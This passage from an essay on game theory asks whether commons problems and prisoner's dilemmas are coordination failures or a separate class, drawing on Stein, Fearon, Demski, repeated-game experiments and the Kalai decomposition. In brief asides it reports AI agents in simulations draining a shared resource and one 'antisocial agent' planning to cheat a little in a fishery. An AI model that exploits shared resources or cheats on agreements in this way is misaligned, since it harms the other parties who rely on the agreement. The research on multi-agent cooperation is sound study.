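| All four overgraze in pasture (b) | Yes | Yes |
| Both hunters hunt hare | Yes | Yes |
| Three herds crowd one meadow in pasture (c) | Yes | No |

The last row may look surprising, since pasture (c) is the purest coordination problem of all. But its arrangement is not an equilibrium, because any of the three herders on the crowded meadow would earn 3 instead of 1 by moving. The economists' test therefore differs from Hammond and colleagues' test of identical goals, although the prisoner's dilemma fails both.

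One commons can have both problems. Suppose the herders of pasture (b) can also clear weeds. Clearing costs a herder 2 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the four, so it leaves him 1 worse off and the group 2 better off. If everyone overgrazes and nobody clears weeds, each gets 2. If they talked, they might agree to graze less, and each would then get 5. If they all cleared weeds as well, each would get 7, but nobody has a reason to clear them. Cooper and John prove more generally that as long as spillovers remain, even the best symmetric equilibrium falls short of what people could achieve together.

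### Which arguments survive

Unanimity is enough for a coordination failure in the loose sense but not in the strict one. The herders in pastures (a) and (b) all prefer universal restraint, but only those in (b) would stick to it once they got there. Nobody is hostile in any of the pastures, so the absence of hostility doesn't distinguish them. It is a fair reason to dislike the word "conflict", but Hammond and colleagues don't include hostility in their definition.

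The argument about cumulative harm does better than one might expect. Go back to the pasture that a third extra animal ruins, at a cost of 10 to each herder, and let an extra animal earn its owner 4 as before. If exactly two herders add one, neither wants to remove it and nobody else wants to add a third. If all four add one, each ends up with −6, but a herder who removed his would get −10, because the other three would still ruin the grass. The ruined pasture is thus the worse of several equilibria, and a coordination failure in the strict sense. (The herders would still disagree about which two of them get the extra animals.)

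The word "avoidable" is also ambiguous. The suspects could both keep quiet, but each would be acting against his own interest. In contrast, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the energy reserve in their model if they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's. The agents drained it anyway under scarcity, which points to shortsightedness more than to the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma.

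In the loose sense, "coordination failure" also covers many outcomes that few people would call by that name. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that in 73 of 175 valid contracts between buyers' and sellers' agents, the two sides had agreed on matching terms but left joint gains unclaimed. Each of those contracts is an avoidable joint loss, as is a war that ends in a settlement both sides could have signed before the fighting. Any avoidable joint loss in a mixed-motive game also counts as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense. On the commons, the two labels therefore apply to the same outcomes, and neither shows whether people would keep to a better arrangement if they reached one.

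## The view that social dilemmas are a class of their own

In *Coordination and collaboration*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) built a classification around that question. He wanted to explain why self-interested states with no authority above them still bind themselves with treaties and shared rules. He argued that they face two kinds of dilemma. They need monitoring when each would gain by cheating on an agreement they all want, but a convention is enough when none would gain by cheating. He counted the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons as the first kind.

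### Collaboration and coordination

States often need no joint rules. For example, a country that sends disaster relief and the country that receives it both get what they want by each deciding alone. The political scientist Robert Keohane called this harmony. He and Robert Axelrod argued in 1985 that cooperation is different from harmony because people need to cooperate only when their interests partly conflict.

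Stein's "dilemma of common interests" arises when independent choices lead to an equilibrium, but everyone would prefer another outcome that is not an equilibrium. The two suspects who confess face this dilemma. To escape it, they need what Stein calls collaboration, meaning rules that define cheating, ways to detect it and some assurance that everyone will comply. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990), which reprints the argument with slight changes, gives the example of the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arms. Coffee-trading countries that divided up the market also set up an elaborate system to monitor one another.

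Sometimes only one party is tempted to defect. Suppose a hunter with the payoffs of the stag hunt teams up with a partner who has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The partner defects whatever the hunter does, so the hunter defects too, and each gets 1. If both cooperated, the partner would get 2 and the hunter 3. Stein notes that in such cases only the tempted party has to give up independent choice, and the other just needs to know that this has happened.

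In a "dilemma of common aversions", people all want to avoid some outcome but do not share a single favourite. Drivers do not much care which side of the road they use, as long as they all use the same one. Alice and Bob care which pub they go to, but would rather meet at either than miss each other. Coordination is enough to solve these dilemmas. For instance, pilots on international flights must be able to speak English with air traffic controllers if they share no other language, and a pilot who ignored this rule would endanger himself.

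Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing in the strict sense that anyone who departs from one immediately loses by doing so, before anyone else retaliates. Once Alice and Bob have settled on the Xavier, Alice would drop from 3 to 0 if she alone went elsewhere, and Bob would drop from 2 to 1 if he alone did.

Bob may still break the convention, but he would do it openly. He could announce that he will drink at the Yggdrasil from now on, and drink there alone until Alice gives in. He loses 1 on each evening alone and gains 1 on each evening after she joins him. This only works if Alice knows what he is doing. A state that cheats on an arms treaty wants to hide it, which is why inspectors are useful there but not in Bob's case.

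A convention may still favour one side. Stein imagines a crossroads where Cadillacs always go ahead of Volkswagens, so the same drivers always benefit. He compares this with the rule that the car on the right goes first, which favours whoever is on the right at the time. If Alice and Bob always meet at the Xavier, she gets 3 and he gets 2. If they take turns, they average 2.5 each.

### One interest in common

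Stein's terms are hard to compare with those of the other frameworks because he uses "common interests" for the prisoner's dilemma, which others treat as the clearest conflict of interest. Both descriptions are accurate. Stein named the game after the one pair of outcomes that both suspects rank the same way, while people who call it a conflict are thinking of the other five pairs, on which the suspects disagree. He reserves "pure conflict" for games in which whatever helps one side hurts the other, so no agreement could suit both.

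Only the players share the interest in cooperating. Other people may be glad when the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma confess, or when companies undercut one another even though they would all earn more by fixing prices. Governments deliberately keep companies in that dilemma by banning price fixing.

Stein also considers whether the commons might be a dilemma of common aversions, since nobody wants the pasture ruined. He rejects the idea because each user would most like to be the only one who uses the resource freely, followed by restraint by everyone, then free use by everyone, and last, holding back while the others do not. Of the three pastures, this account is true only of (a), where a herder's payoffs for these outcomes are 2.5, 0, −2 and −4.5. In pasture (b), where any overgrazing ruins the grass, a herder likes universal restraint best. In pasture (c), the herders only want to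 avoid crowding one meadow.

The difference shows up if we ask what one party gains or loses by breaking a good agreement while everyone else keeps to it.

| Agreement | What one party gains or loses by breaking it | What Stein prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Both suspects keep quiet | +1 | Collaboration |
| All restrain in pasture (a) | +2.5 | Collaboration |
| Both drivers swerve in Chicken | +1 | Collaboration |
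| One named driver swerves in Chicken | −1 | Coordination |
| Alice and Bob meet at the Xavier | −3 for Alice, −1 for Bob | Coordination |
| Two herds on each meadow in pasture (c) | −2 | Coordination |
| Both hunters hunt stag | −1 | At most, assurance |
| All restrain in pasture (b) | −3 | At most, assurance |

Chicken appears twice because, as Stein explains in a note, the drivers can agree on two different things. They can settle who gives way, which is coordination, or they can both swerve and accept their second-best outcome, in which case each has to watch the other.

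The stag hunt fits neither of his dilemmas. He thinks that players who know each other's preferences will converge on the outcome they all like best, so they need no joint decision. At most they want reassurance, as when some states insist on a treaty before they hand over fugitives. This seems doubtful for a large group sharing pasture (b). Each herder would have to be almost certain that every other herder would show restraint, and knowing that the others prefer restraint does not make anyone that certain.

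### Different games and different rules

Three years later, Snidal (1985) complained in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* that political scientists had come to treat the prisoner's dilemma as if it were the only problem of cooperation. He compared it with a coordination model, varying the number of strategies, rounds and players and the distribution of power. The solutions differed in how much they relied on institutions, how stable and adaptable they were, and what part a dominant state played. He meant the coordination model to supplement the prisoner's dilemma, not to replace it.

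The games used so far show how such differences can arise as the number of players grows. In pasture (a), more herders make cheating more attractive, because the owner of an extra animal bears a smaller share of the damage. With a convention, more people make switching less attractive. If people gain 1 from each other person who speaks their language, someone who switches languages alone loses 1 in a group of two and 99 in a group of a hundred. A large group's convention is therefore very stable, but also hard to replace with a better one.

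More options cause trouble in both coordination games and social dilemmas, for different reasons. If two friends each pick at random between two equally good pubs, they meet half the time, and with ten pubs they meet one time in ten. In a social dilemma, extra options let someone cheat a little, as the antisocial agent in the simulated fishery planned to do.

Power matters in both. If Alice is the stronger party, she can insist on the Xavier. In the pasture, a big herder may end up worse off for being big. Suppose he bears three-quarters of any damage and the other three herders split the rest. An extra animal would earn him 4 and cost him 4.5, so he holds back. Each small herder still gains 3.5 by adding one, and if all three do, the big herder loses 13.5. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of international regimes*, describe a similar view of dominant states, in which such a state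 may benefit so much from an orderly system that it pays for the system even if others don't, while weaker states contribute nothing and in effect exploit the dominant one.

Scholars outside international relations have drawn the same distinction. The political scientist Holzinger argues that researchers have traditionally treated providing common goods as a prisoner's dilemma, although different goods create different problems and call for different institutions. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit made a similar argument about social norms before Stein, in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977). She matched three types of norm to three types of situation: prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems, and unequal arrangements that the better-off want to preserve.

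Sunstein's *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's book, distinguishes prisoner's dilemma norms from coordination norms. People in a prisoner's dilemma need a norm backed by sanctions, such as one requiring them to pay their taxes or keep off a neighbour's lawn. Ullmann-Margalit thought such norms matter more as the group gets larger and its membership less definite. Coordination norms are simpler because people's interests coincide, or nearly do. Friends who have to meet somewhere in New York may settle on Grand Central Station, and if they meet often, the habit becomes a norm. When a coordination problem is new, an authority may have to announce a solution.

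The two types are closer than this suggests. Ullmann-Margalit held that social pressure supports coordination norms too, and that it slightly changes the payoffs. Sunstein replies that strong pressure could change them a great deal. He also thinks that most people would pay their taxes even if nobody were watching, because they believe it is right. A sense of wrongdoing can then partly replace a sanction. But he sees a difference in how people feel when they slip up, since someone who waits at the wrong station feels stupid but hardly ashamed.

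Ullmann-Margalit's evidence is limited because she offered what she called a rational reconstruction, an account of how norms could have arisen, without a history of how they did. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, was unsure whether she meant that norms emerge from these problems or merely that the two can be correlated. Sunstein would drop the claim about origins and keep the one about what norms do. On that reading the book still supports Stein, since a norm has to do more when people want to break it than when they only need to know where to meet.

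### A third place in the study of AI

In a research agenda on advanced AI, Clifton also treats social dilemmas as a separate category, listing them alongside destructive conflict and coercion as ways in which AI systems, or people who rely on them, may fail to cooperate. In coercion, one party threatens to harm another unless it gives in, and carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too.

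Clifton's main example of destructive conflict is a war over territory. Suppose the land is worth 10, two countries are equally likely to win it, and fighting costs each of them 3. Each can expect 2 from a war, but 5 if they let a fair simulation of the war decide who gets the land. Clifton concludes that such wars more plausibly happen because countries hide what they know about their own strength, or cannot trust each other to honour a settlement. He does not think indivisible land is a good explanation, since a simulation could still decide who gets it.

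That last explanation raises Stein's problem again. A country that loses the simulation gets nothing, while fighting would still bring it an expected 2, so it gains by breaking an agreement that both countries wanted. Some destructive conflicts therefore contain the feature that is supposed to set social dilemmas apart. Clifton does not claim that his three categories are mutually exclusive, and he says that many of the failures he has in mind can be understood as mutual defection in a social dilemma.

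Clifton's category of social dilemmas is also wider than Stein's, because it includes the stag hunt. Inspectors would be the right remedy for a social dilemma such as an arms race, but they might well be the wrong one for a stag hunt, where the two hunters only need to reassure each other.

### The incentive to cheat

The best case for a separate class is that in the prisoner's dilemma, all the players prefer an agreement to what happens without one, yet each would gain by breaking it. A pure conflict has no agreement that all the players prefer. The pub game and the stag hunt have one, but no player would gain by breaking it.

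Hammond and colleagues' broad "conflict" and the loose sense of "coordination failure" both group the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma with people who would keep an agreement once they had made it. Anyone deciding whether to pay for monitoring needs to know whether the parties have an incentive to cheat, and only Stein's classification is based on that.

But real situations tend to contain both problems. Pasture (a) has both if the grass can carry one extra animal without harm and each further one does 6 of damage, shared equally as before. If all four herders add an animal, each ends up with −0.5. If only one does, he gets 4 and the others get 0, which is better for everyone. The herders will want to agree on one extra animal, but each will want it to be his own. Once they have chosen the owner, each of the other three can still gain 2.5 by sneaking in an animal. So they have to bargain,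 as Alice and Bob do, and then watch one another, because each is tempted to cheat, as the suspects are. James Fearon later made this combination the centre of a broader criticism of the literature on international cooperation.

The game can also change while people are playing it. Stein reports that for a long time states let each other claim any free radio frequency, and they had good reason not to jam one another. As the number of states grew and the airwaves filled up, some newer states came to think that not broadcasting at all was worse than having their signal jammed. In the payoffs used here, this preference swaps the 0 and the 1 in Chicken, which turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Those states stopped accepting the old convention and called for a planned allocation.

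Haggard and Simmons add that identifying the game that states are playing may be as hard as solving it. Scholars are tempted to infer the payoffs from the outcome. If they call a situation a prisoner's dilemma because the treaty has inspectors, they can't then cite the inspectors as evidence that prisoner's dilemmas require them. The sceptics also doubt that game theory can explain why an institution takes the form it does, which is what Stein wanted it to explain.

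A defender can answer the point about mixtures fairly well. The four herders can draw up a rota for the extra animal, so that each averages 1, and separately count the animals on the pasture. They need both, because the rota would not stop anyone from sneaking in another animal and the count would not determine whose turn it is. They can see that they need both only if they keep the two problems apart. But the defender then has to give up the idea that every commons belongs in a single class, because the same four herders on one pasture have one problem of each sort.

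## The view that repetition turns a dilemma into a coordination problem

Every game so far has ended after a single choice, but herders who share a pasture will meet again next summer. Anyone who secretly adds an animal this year has to consider how his neighbours will respond when they find out. If he would lose more from their response than he gains from the animal, he has no reason to cheat, and he only needs to know whether the others will hold back too. Some writers conclude that most real prisoner's dilemmas are coordination problems.

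The argument is much older than game theory. Skyrms finds it in Thomas Hobbes, who imagined a "Foole" willing to break his agreements whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that the Foole had forgotten the future, since nobody who knew what he was like would accept him as a partner again. Skyrms worked through this reply with numbers and showed that taking the future into account turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

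### From one round to many

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each gives the next round a weight *d* relative to the present one. The weight may reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. Payoffs below are per-round averages that give later rounds less weight in this way, so a player who gets 2 in every round averages 2.

A player with a trigger strategy cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Two such players get 2 each per round. If one of them defects, he gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, which averages 3(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 3 − 2*d*. He gains nothing if this is at most 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium when *d* is at least 1/2. This threshold is the one-round gain from defecting (3 − 2) divided by the gap between the temptation and punishment payoffs (3 − 1).

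Now let *d* be 0.75. Against someone who always defects, the trigger player gets 0 once and 1 from then on, which averages 0.75. His opponent gets 3 once and then 1, which averages 1.5.

| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, *d* = 0.75 | Other uses the trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the trigger** | 2, 2 | 0.75, 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 1.5, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. Each player does best to use the trigger strategy if the other does (2 rather than 1.5) and to defect if the other always defects (1 rather than 0.75). Greed has dropped from 1 to −0.5, so neither player is tempted to exploit a cooperative partner any longer. Fear has dropped from 1 to 0.25 but is still positive.

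Skyrms used a weight of *d* = 0.6, at which the trigger is an equilibrium but a cautious player would still avoid it. If the opponent is equally likely to use either strategy, the trigger earns 1.3 on average and constant defection earns 1.4. In general, the trigger averages (2 + *d*)/2 against such an opponent and constant defection averages (4 − 2*d*)/2, so the trigger is the safer choice only when *d* exceeds 2/3.

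A player should use the trigger strategy if he thinks the chance that the other player will use it is above (1 − *d*)/*d*. This threshold is 100 per cent when *d* is 1/2, 50 per cent when it is 2/3, 33 per cent when it is 0.75 and 11 per cent when it is 0.9. When *d* is between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation can last once two people have established it, but starting it is a gamble. Skyrms therefore says that the future has transformed the problem of cooperation without solving it.

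### Many deals to choose from

The repeated game has other good equilibria besides mutual cooperation. According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than he could guarantee himself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee himself 1 by always defecting, so any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 can be sustained in this way.

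Abram Demski compares the repeated dilemma to the Schelling pub game in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020). The repeated dilemma has many efficient equilibria, the players rank them differently, and both lose if they aim for different ones. Suppose Alice cooperates two-thirds of the time and threatens never to cooperate again if Bob ever defects. If Bob complies, she averages 2⅓ and he averages 1⅓. Bob is being exploited, but he still does better than the 1 he would get if they both defected forever. He could make the same demand of her, and if neither gives way, both threats take effect and each gets 1.

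Unequal deals require a longer expected future than equal ones. If Alice defects in every third round, Bob is most tempted to cheat in the round just before she defects, and he will keep to the arrangement only if *d* is at least about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for equal cooperation.

The comparison with the pub game is also imperfect. If Alice and Bob each give in to the other's demand, they always cooperate and get 2 each, whereas two friends who both give in miss each other. The choice between insisting and giving in is closer to Chicken. Demski concedes that equal cooperation is the obvious fair solution to the textbook dilemma, but points out that real situations are rarely so symmetrical.

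*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what goes wrong without symmetry. Two players must choose the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays them 2 each. The first has the larger total and the second is more equal, while tossing a coin between them maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, another reasonable standard of fairness. Two companies could each train an agent to be fair, and the agents could still fail to agree because they follow different standards. Stastny and colleagues found that learning algorithms designed to promote cooperation failed in games like this. Agents that could switch between standards did better, but an agent that is too willing to switch is easy to exploit.

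A reader of Demski's essay checked how many real dilemmas fit this description, using five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma. He judged that climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race were all much like the pub game. Advertising was not, because the law generally forbids rival companies to agree on how much to advertise. Doping in sport was mixed, because an individual athlete faces a prisoner's dilemma with an authority that punishes cheats, while those who set up the authority have to bargain over its rules. He counted doping as a fit, which made four out of five. These were one person's informal judgements, and the doping result depends on whose decision he considered.

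### Terms first, enforcement second

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, used a single model for both the choice of a deal and the temptation to break it. He objected to the idea, which he found in Stein and Snidal, that an international issue is either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty on arms or trade can take many forms, so states must first bargain over which one to adopt and then enforce it. In his model, two states each hold out for the deal they prefer, and both lose out while there is no agreement, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping to the deal.

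Political scientists had generally thought that a longer future makes cooperation easier. Fearon agrees that it makes a deal easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes a better deal more worth waiting for. Suppose Alice gets 1 more per round from the arrangement that favours her than from the one that favours Bob. If *d*, the chance of another round, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of rounds rises from 2 to 10. Her total gain from getting her preferred arrangement rises by the same amount, while she loses no more than before from each round spent arguing.

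Fearon gives a numerical example in which the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discounted it by only 5 per cent, his formula would give 39 per cent, and the average wait would double from one year to two.

Fearon applies this to the early Cold War. In the 1950s American officials said they could not trust a disarmament treaty without inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union rejected for fear of spying. Reconnaissance satellites eased that problem in the 1960s, and the talks that led to the 1972 agreements then stalled mainly over which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had already argued in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not keep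 up the race forever, so the United States should not give up its advantage for little in return. Fearon concludes that the two sides were holding out for better terms as well as failing to trust each other.

Fearon warns against inferring from such cases that bargaining is a bigger obstacle than cheating. States that expect a treaty to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so their cases never enter the record. His prediction about longer futures is also hard to test, because he had no good way to measure how much leaders value the future. In addition, his model allows only two possible deals, and theorists disagree about whether the delays persist when the parties can offer any compromise.

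### What people do in the laboratory

If a repeated dilemma is a stag hunt, whether people cooperate should depend on how risky cooperation is, as well as on whether they could sustain it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The subjects knew the chance of another round, and they played several repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game, depending on whether the payoffs and the chance of continuing passed the thresholds for sustainability and for risk.

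| | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is not an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation is an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation is not the safer bet** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| **Cooperation is the safer bet** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not the safer bet, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperated about as rarely as in one-off games. A small experiment in their survey shows the difference clearly. With payoffs equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 75 per cent chance of another round, an estimated 30 per cent of subjects always defected. The experimenters also tried the equivalent of a temptation of 4 and a sucker's payoff of −1. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but it was no longer the safer bet, and 64 per cent always defected. (The two groups had only 22 and 28 subjects.)

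Passing the threshold does not guarantee cooperation, however. Cooperation rates varied widely among games in which cooperating was the safer bet, and they were high only when the conditions were very favourable. The threshold is a better guide than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium, but people do not suddenly switch from defecting to cooperating once a game passes it.

Experiments with communication offer another test, because talking should help players a lot if they face a coordination problem. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, studied a repeated game in which fewer than 1 per cent of subjects cooperated at first. When they let subjects chat before playing, initial cooperation rose to 95 per cent, and cooperation later in the game was 80 per cent. When they then reduced the weight of the future until cooperation was barely an equilibrium,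 the benefit of chatting disappeared. Talk helped when the players had a robust agreement to settle on, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

Boczoń and colleagues also found some support for Demski's comparison with the pub game. In one version, a group of four succeeded if any two of them cooperated. People cooperated less in these groups than in pairs where both had to cooperate, even though the group's task sounds easier. Each person preferred to be one of the two who got a free ride, and the group had to work out who that would be.

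### When the future cannot enforce a deal

If two people will never meet again, *d* is 0 and they face the original dilemma. A long game with a known last round has a similar problem. Neither player has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. One reader objected to Demski's essay on these grounds, since human lives are finite. Another replied that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if nobody knows which round will be the last.

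Experiments with language models show why it matters when players expect the game to end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent over 15 rounds. If the last round had been common knowledge, standard theory would predict defection throughout, but the models had not been told when the game would end, so their cooperation may have been rational. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments with different chances of stopping after each round. When that chance was 75 per cent, Google's Gemini model always defected, while OpenAI's model always cooperated. With the payoffs used here and so few rounds expected, defection is the better choice even against a trigger player, so fear of retaliation can't explain why OpenAI's model cooperated.

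#### Strangers and hidden actions

People who keep changing partners may also lack an effective threat against defection. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, subjects played a game with payoffs equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 90 per cent chance of another round. Those with a fixed partner cooperated more as they gained experience. Others played each round with a random, anonymous member of their group of 6 or 14. Anyone who met a defector could start defecting too, and the threat of this spreading through the whole group could in theory have sustained cooperation, but cooperation soon fell to about the level of one-off games. In another experiment, with groups of four, people cooperated more when they could see who had done what.

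Retaliation also depends on detecting the cheating. If a cheat gets 3 for *k* rounds before his partner notices, cooperation is an equilibrium only when *dᵏ* is at least 1/2. This requires a *d* of at least 0.87 for a delay of five rounds and 0.93 for ten.

Occasional mistakes do less damage. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which each player privately saw a report of their partner's choice that was false 10 per cent of the time. In the later games, 61 per cent cooperated in the first round, compared with 65 per cent of those who always saw accurate reports. In a different experiment, initial cooperation was 78 per cent when reports were 90 per cent accurate but 44 per cent when they were 60 per cent accurate. The 44 per cent figure is close to the 43 per cent that Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect if the same game were played only once.

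#### Larger groups

Suppose the four herders of pasture (a) all hold back until somebody adds an animal, after which they all add one every year. A herder who cheats gains 2.5 in the first year and gets −2 in each later year, so holding back is an equilibrium when *d* is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. That is not much higher than the threshold for two players.

Trust is a bigger obstacle. When *d* is 0.75, a player in the two-person game needs to be only 33 per cent confident in his partner. If a herder's three neighbours decide independently, he must be about 75 per cent confident in each of them. This is nearly the same as the 74 per cent he would need in a single season on pasture (b), the four-person stag hunt. With a hundred herders, the figure rises to 99.6 per cent.

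Boczoń and colleagues tested whether group size affects people in this way. Cooperation later in the game was lower among four players than among two, as expected if people judge each of the others separately. If subjects had expected all the other players to do the same thing, adding more players would have made no difference. The calculation did not predict their first choices well. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) emphasises that, besides size, cooperation in a large population also depends on who interacts with whom, what they know and how they can reward or punish one another.

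#### Damage that lasts

Some betrayals leave the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon notes that a faction gaining power after a civil war may break the settlement once and permanently weaken its opponents. If a player who cheated could get a payoff of 3 in every round from then on, they would not settle for 2, however much they valued the future.

A ruined fishery is different because the cheat loses it too. Suppose one defection brings him 3 today but leaves everyone with nothing afterwards. Cooperation is then an equilibrium when *d* is at least 1/3, a weaker condition than the usual 1/2. The threat of ruin can therefore deter cheating, provided each user knows that his own catch could cause the collapse.

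Repetition may encourage less cooperation when people can't learn from earlier games. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how cooperation would change as the chance of another round rose from about 10 to about 90 per cent. It would rise from 49 to 62 per cent in the first repeated game, but from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth. Subjects needed practice before they took full account of the future, and a fishing community may have only one fishery to learn from.

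Users of a changing resource may not retaliate against overuse. In an experiment by Vespa, also covered in the survey, people drew on a common pool that grew back at a fixed rate. Most often, they decided how much to take based on how much was left rather than on how others had behaved, so they did not punish overuse. They ignored others' behavior less often when full cooperation paid more.

### Where the game begins and ends

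When *d* is 0.75, two players face a prisoner's dilemma in a single round but a stag hunt over the whole relationship. Stein's test, which measures what a player gains by breaking a good agreement, gives +1 for the round and −0.5 per round for the relationship. Cooper and John's strict definition also classifies the two cases differently. Endless mutual defection is a coordination failure because the players are stuck in the worse of several equilibria, while a single mutual defection is not.

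Demski extends the view further, to reputations, enforceable contracts and players that can read each other's source code. Any of these can make cooperation an equilibrium, but enforcement is still necessary. A trigger strategy is a form of enforcement because each player watches the other and punishes cheating. Calling the repeated game a coordination problem assumes that players can do this. When the reports in the experiment became too unreliable, people behaved much as they would in a one-off dilemma, although the payoffs for each round had not changed.

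Whether most dilemmas are coordination problems depends partly on who will meet again, what they can see and what will be left to share. The evidence favours the coordination view for pairs and small groups who know one another and expect to go on meeting, but that evidence is much weaker for strangers and large groups. The answer can also differ between decisions within a single case. In doping, for example, an athlete tempted to take a banned drug faces a different decision from officials negotiating how to test for it.

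## Whether payoffs alone settle the classification

The earlier count, in which the two suspects agreed on one pair of outcomes out of six, was a crude measure of how much of a prisoner's dilemma is shared interest and how much is conflict, because it used the order of the payoffs but ignored their size. Game theorists have a method that uses both the order and the size of the payoffs in a single round, but they also have a second method that seems to give the opposite answer.

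### A shared part and an opposed part

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) splits every two-person game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their two payoffs. In the competitive part, each player gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so whatever one gains the other loses. The two parts add up to the original game. For the standard prisoner's dilemma, the parts look like this.

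| Shared part | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

| Opposed part | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

In the shared part, a player gains 0.5 by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the opposed part, he gains 1.5 by defecting. Defecting therefore gains him 1 overall, the same as in the original game.

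A player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 2. This raises the pair's total payoff by 1, and half of that is 0.5. But it also lowers his payoff relative to the other player's by 3, and half of that is 1.5.

A common-interest game has no opposed part. In the pub game, Alice and Bob each gain only 0.5 in the opposed part by going to their own favourite pub. In the shared part, they each get 2.5 for meeting at either pub and at most 1 for missing each other.

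The Kalais note in an earlier draft, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), that the split extends easily to more players. In pasture (a), an extra animal costs the group 2, which lowers the average by 0.5, while its owner gains 2.5. The shared pull towards restraint is 0.5 and the opposed pull towards adding an animal is 3. For the hundred herders whose objectives looked nearly identical, both pulls are tiny, but the opposed pull (0.099) still outweighs the shared pull (0.059).

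### The cooperation index

Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, with *b* greater than *c*. These letters had different meanings in the pasture example. The temptation is then *b*, the reward *b* − *c*, the punishment 0 and the sucker's payoff −*c*. The standard game has *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.

The shared pull towards cooperating is (*b* − *c*)/2, and the opposed pull towards defecting is (*b* + *c*)/2, which is larger by *c*. The ratio of the first to the second is (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), which equals reward minus punishment, divided by temptation minus sucker's payoff. For the standard game it is 1/3. Grinberg and Hristova write that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah introduced this ratio in 1965 as the cooperation index, and that people cooperate more when it is higher.

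The next table keeps *b* at 2 and makes cooperating cheaper.

| Cost of cooperating (*c*) | Shared pull | Opposed pull | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.99 |

The index is below 1 in every prisoner's dilemma because the reward and the punishment both lie between the temptation and the sucker's payoff. By this measure, the opposed part is therefore always larger, though possibly by very little. When helping costs exactly 0, the two parts cancel out and a player has no reason to defect, although AI agents sometimes fail to help even then.

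A high index does not always mean a small temptation to defect. If *c* stays at 1 and *b* rises from 2 to 20, the index rises from 0.33 to 0.90, but a player still gains 1 by defecting, so his promise to cooperate is no more credible than before.

The index also does not identify the game. In the stag hunt that Skyrms used, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the index is (4 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 1/3, the same as for the standard prisoner's dilemma. Yet two hunters who agreed to hunt stag would both want to keep the agreement. The index averages over what the other player might do, so it does not show that a hunter's best choice depends on the other hunter's.

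The index is a fairly good guide to how people behave, however. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe it as a measure of how far collective benefit and private gain conflict, with a higher value meaning less conflict. They had 154 students and 119 online workers play eight one-shot dilemmas without learning the results between games, and another 1,601 online workers each play one of the eight. The index ranged from 0.13 to 0.59. Across all the groups, cooperation was about 3 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in the index, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average cooperation rates.

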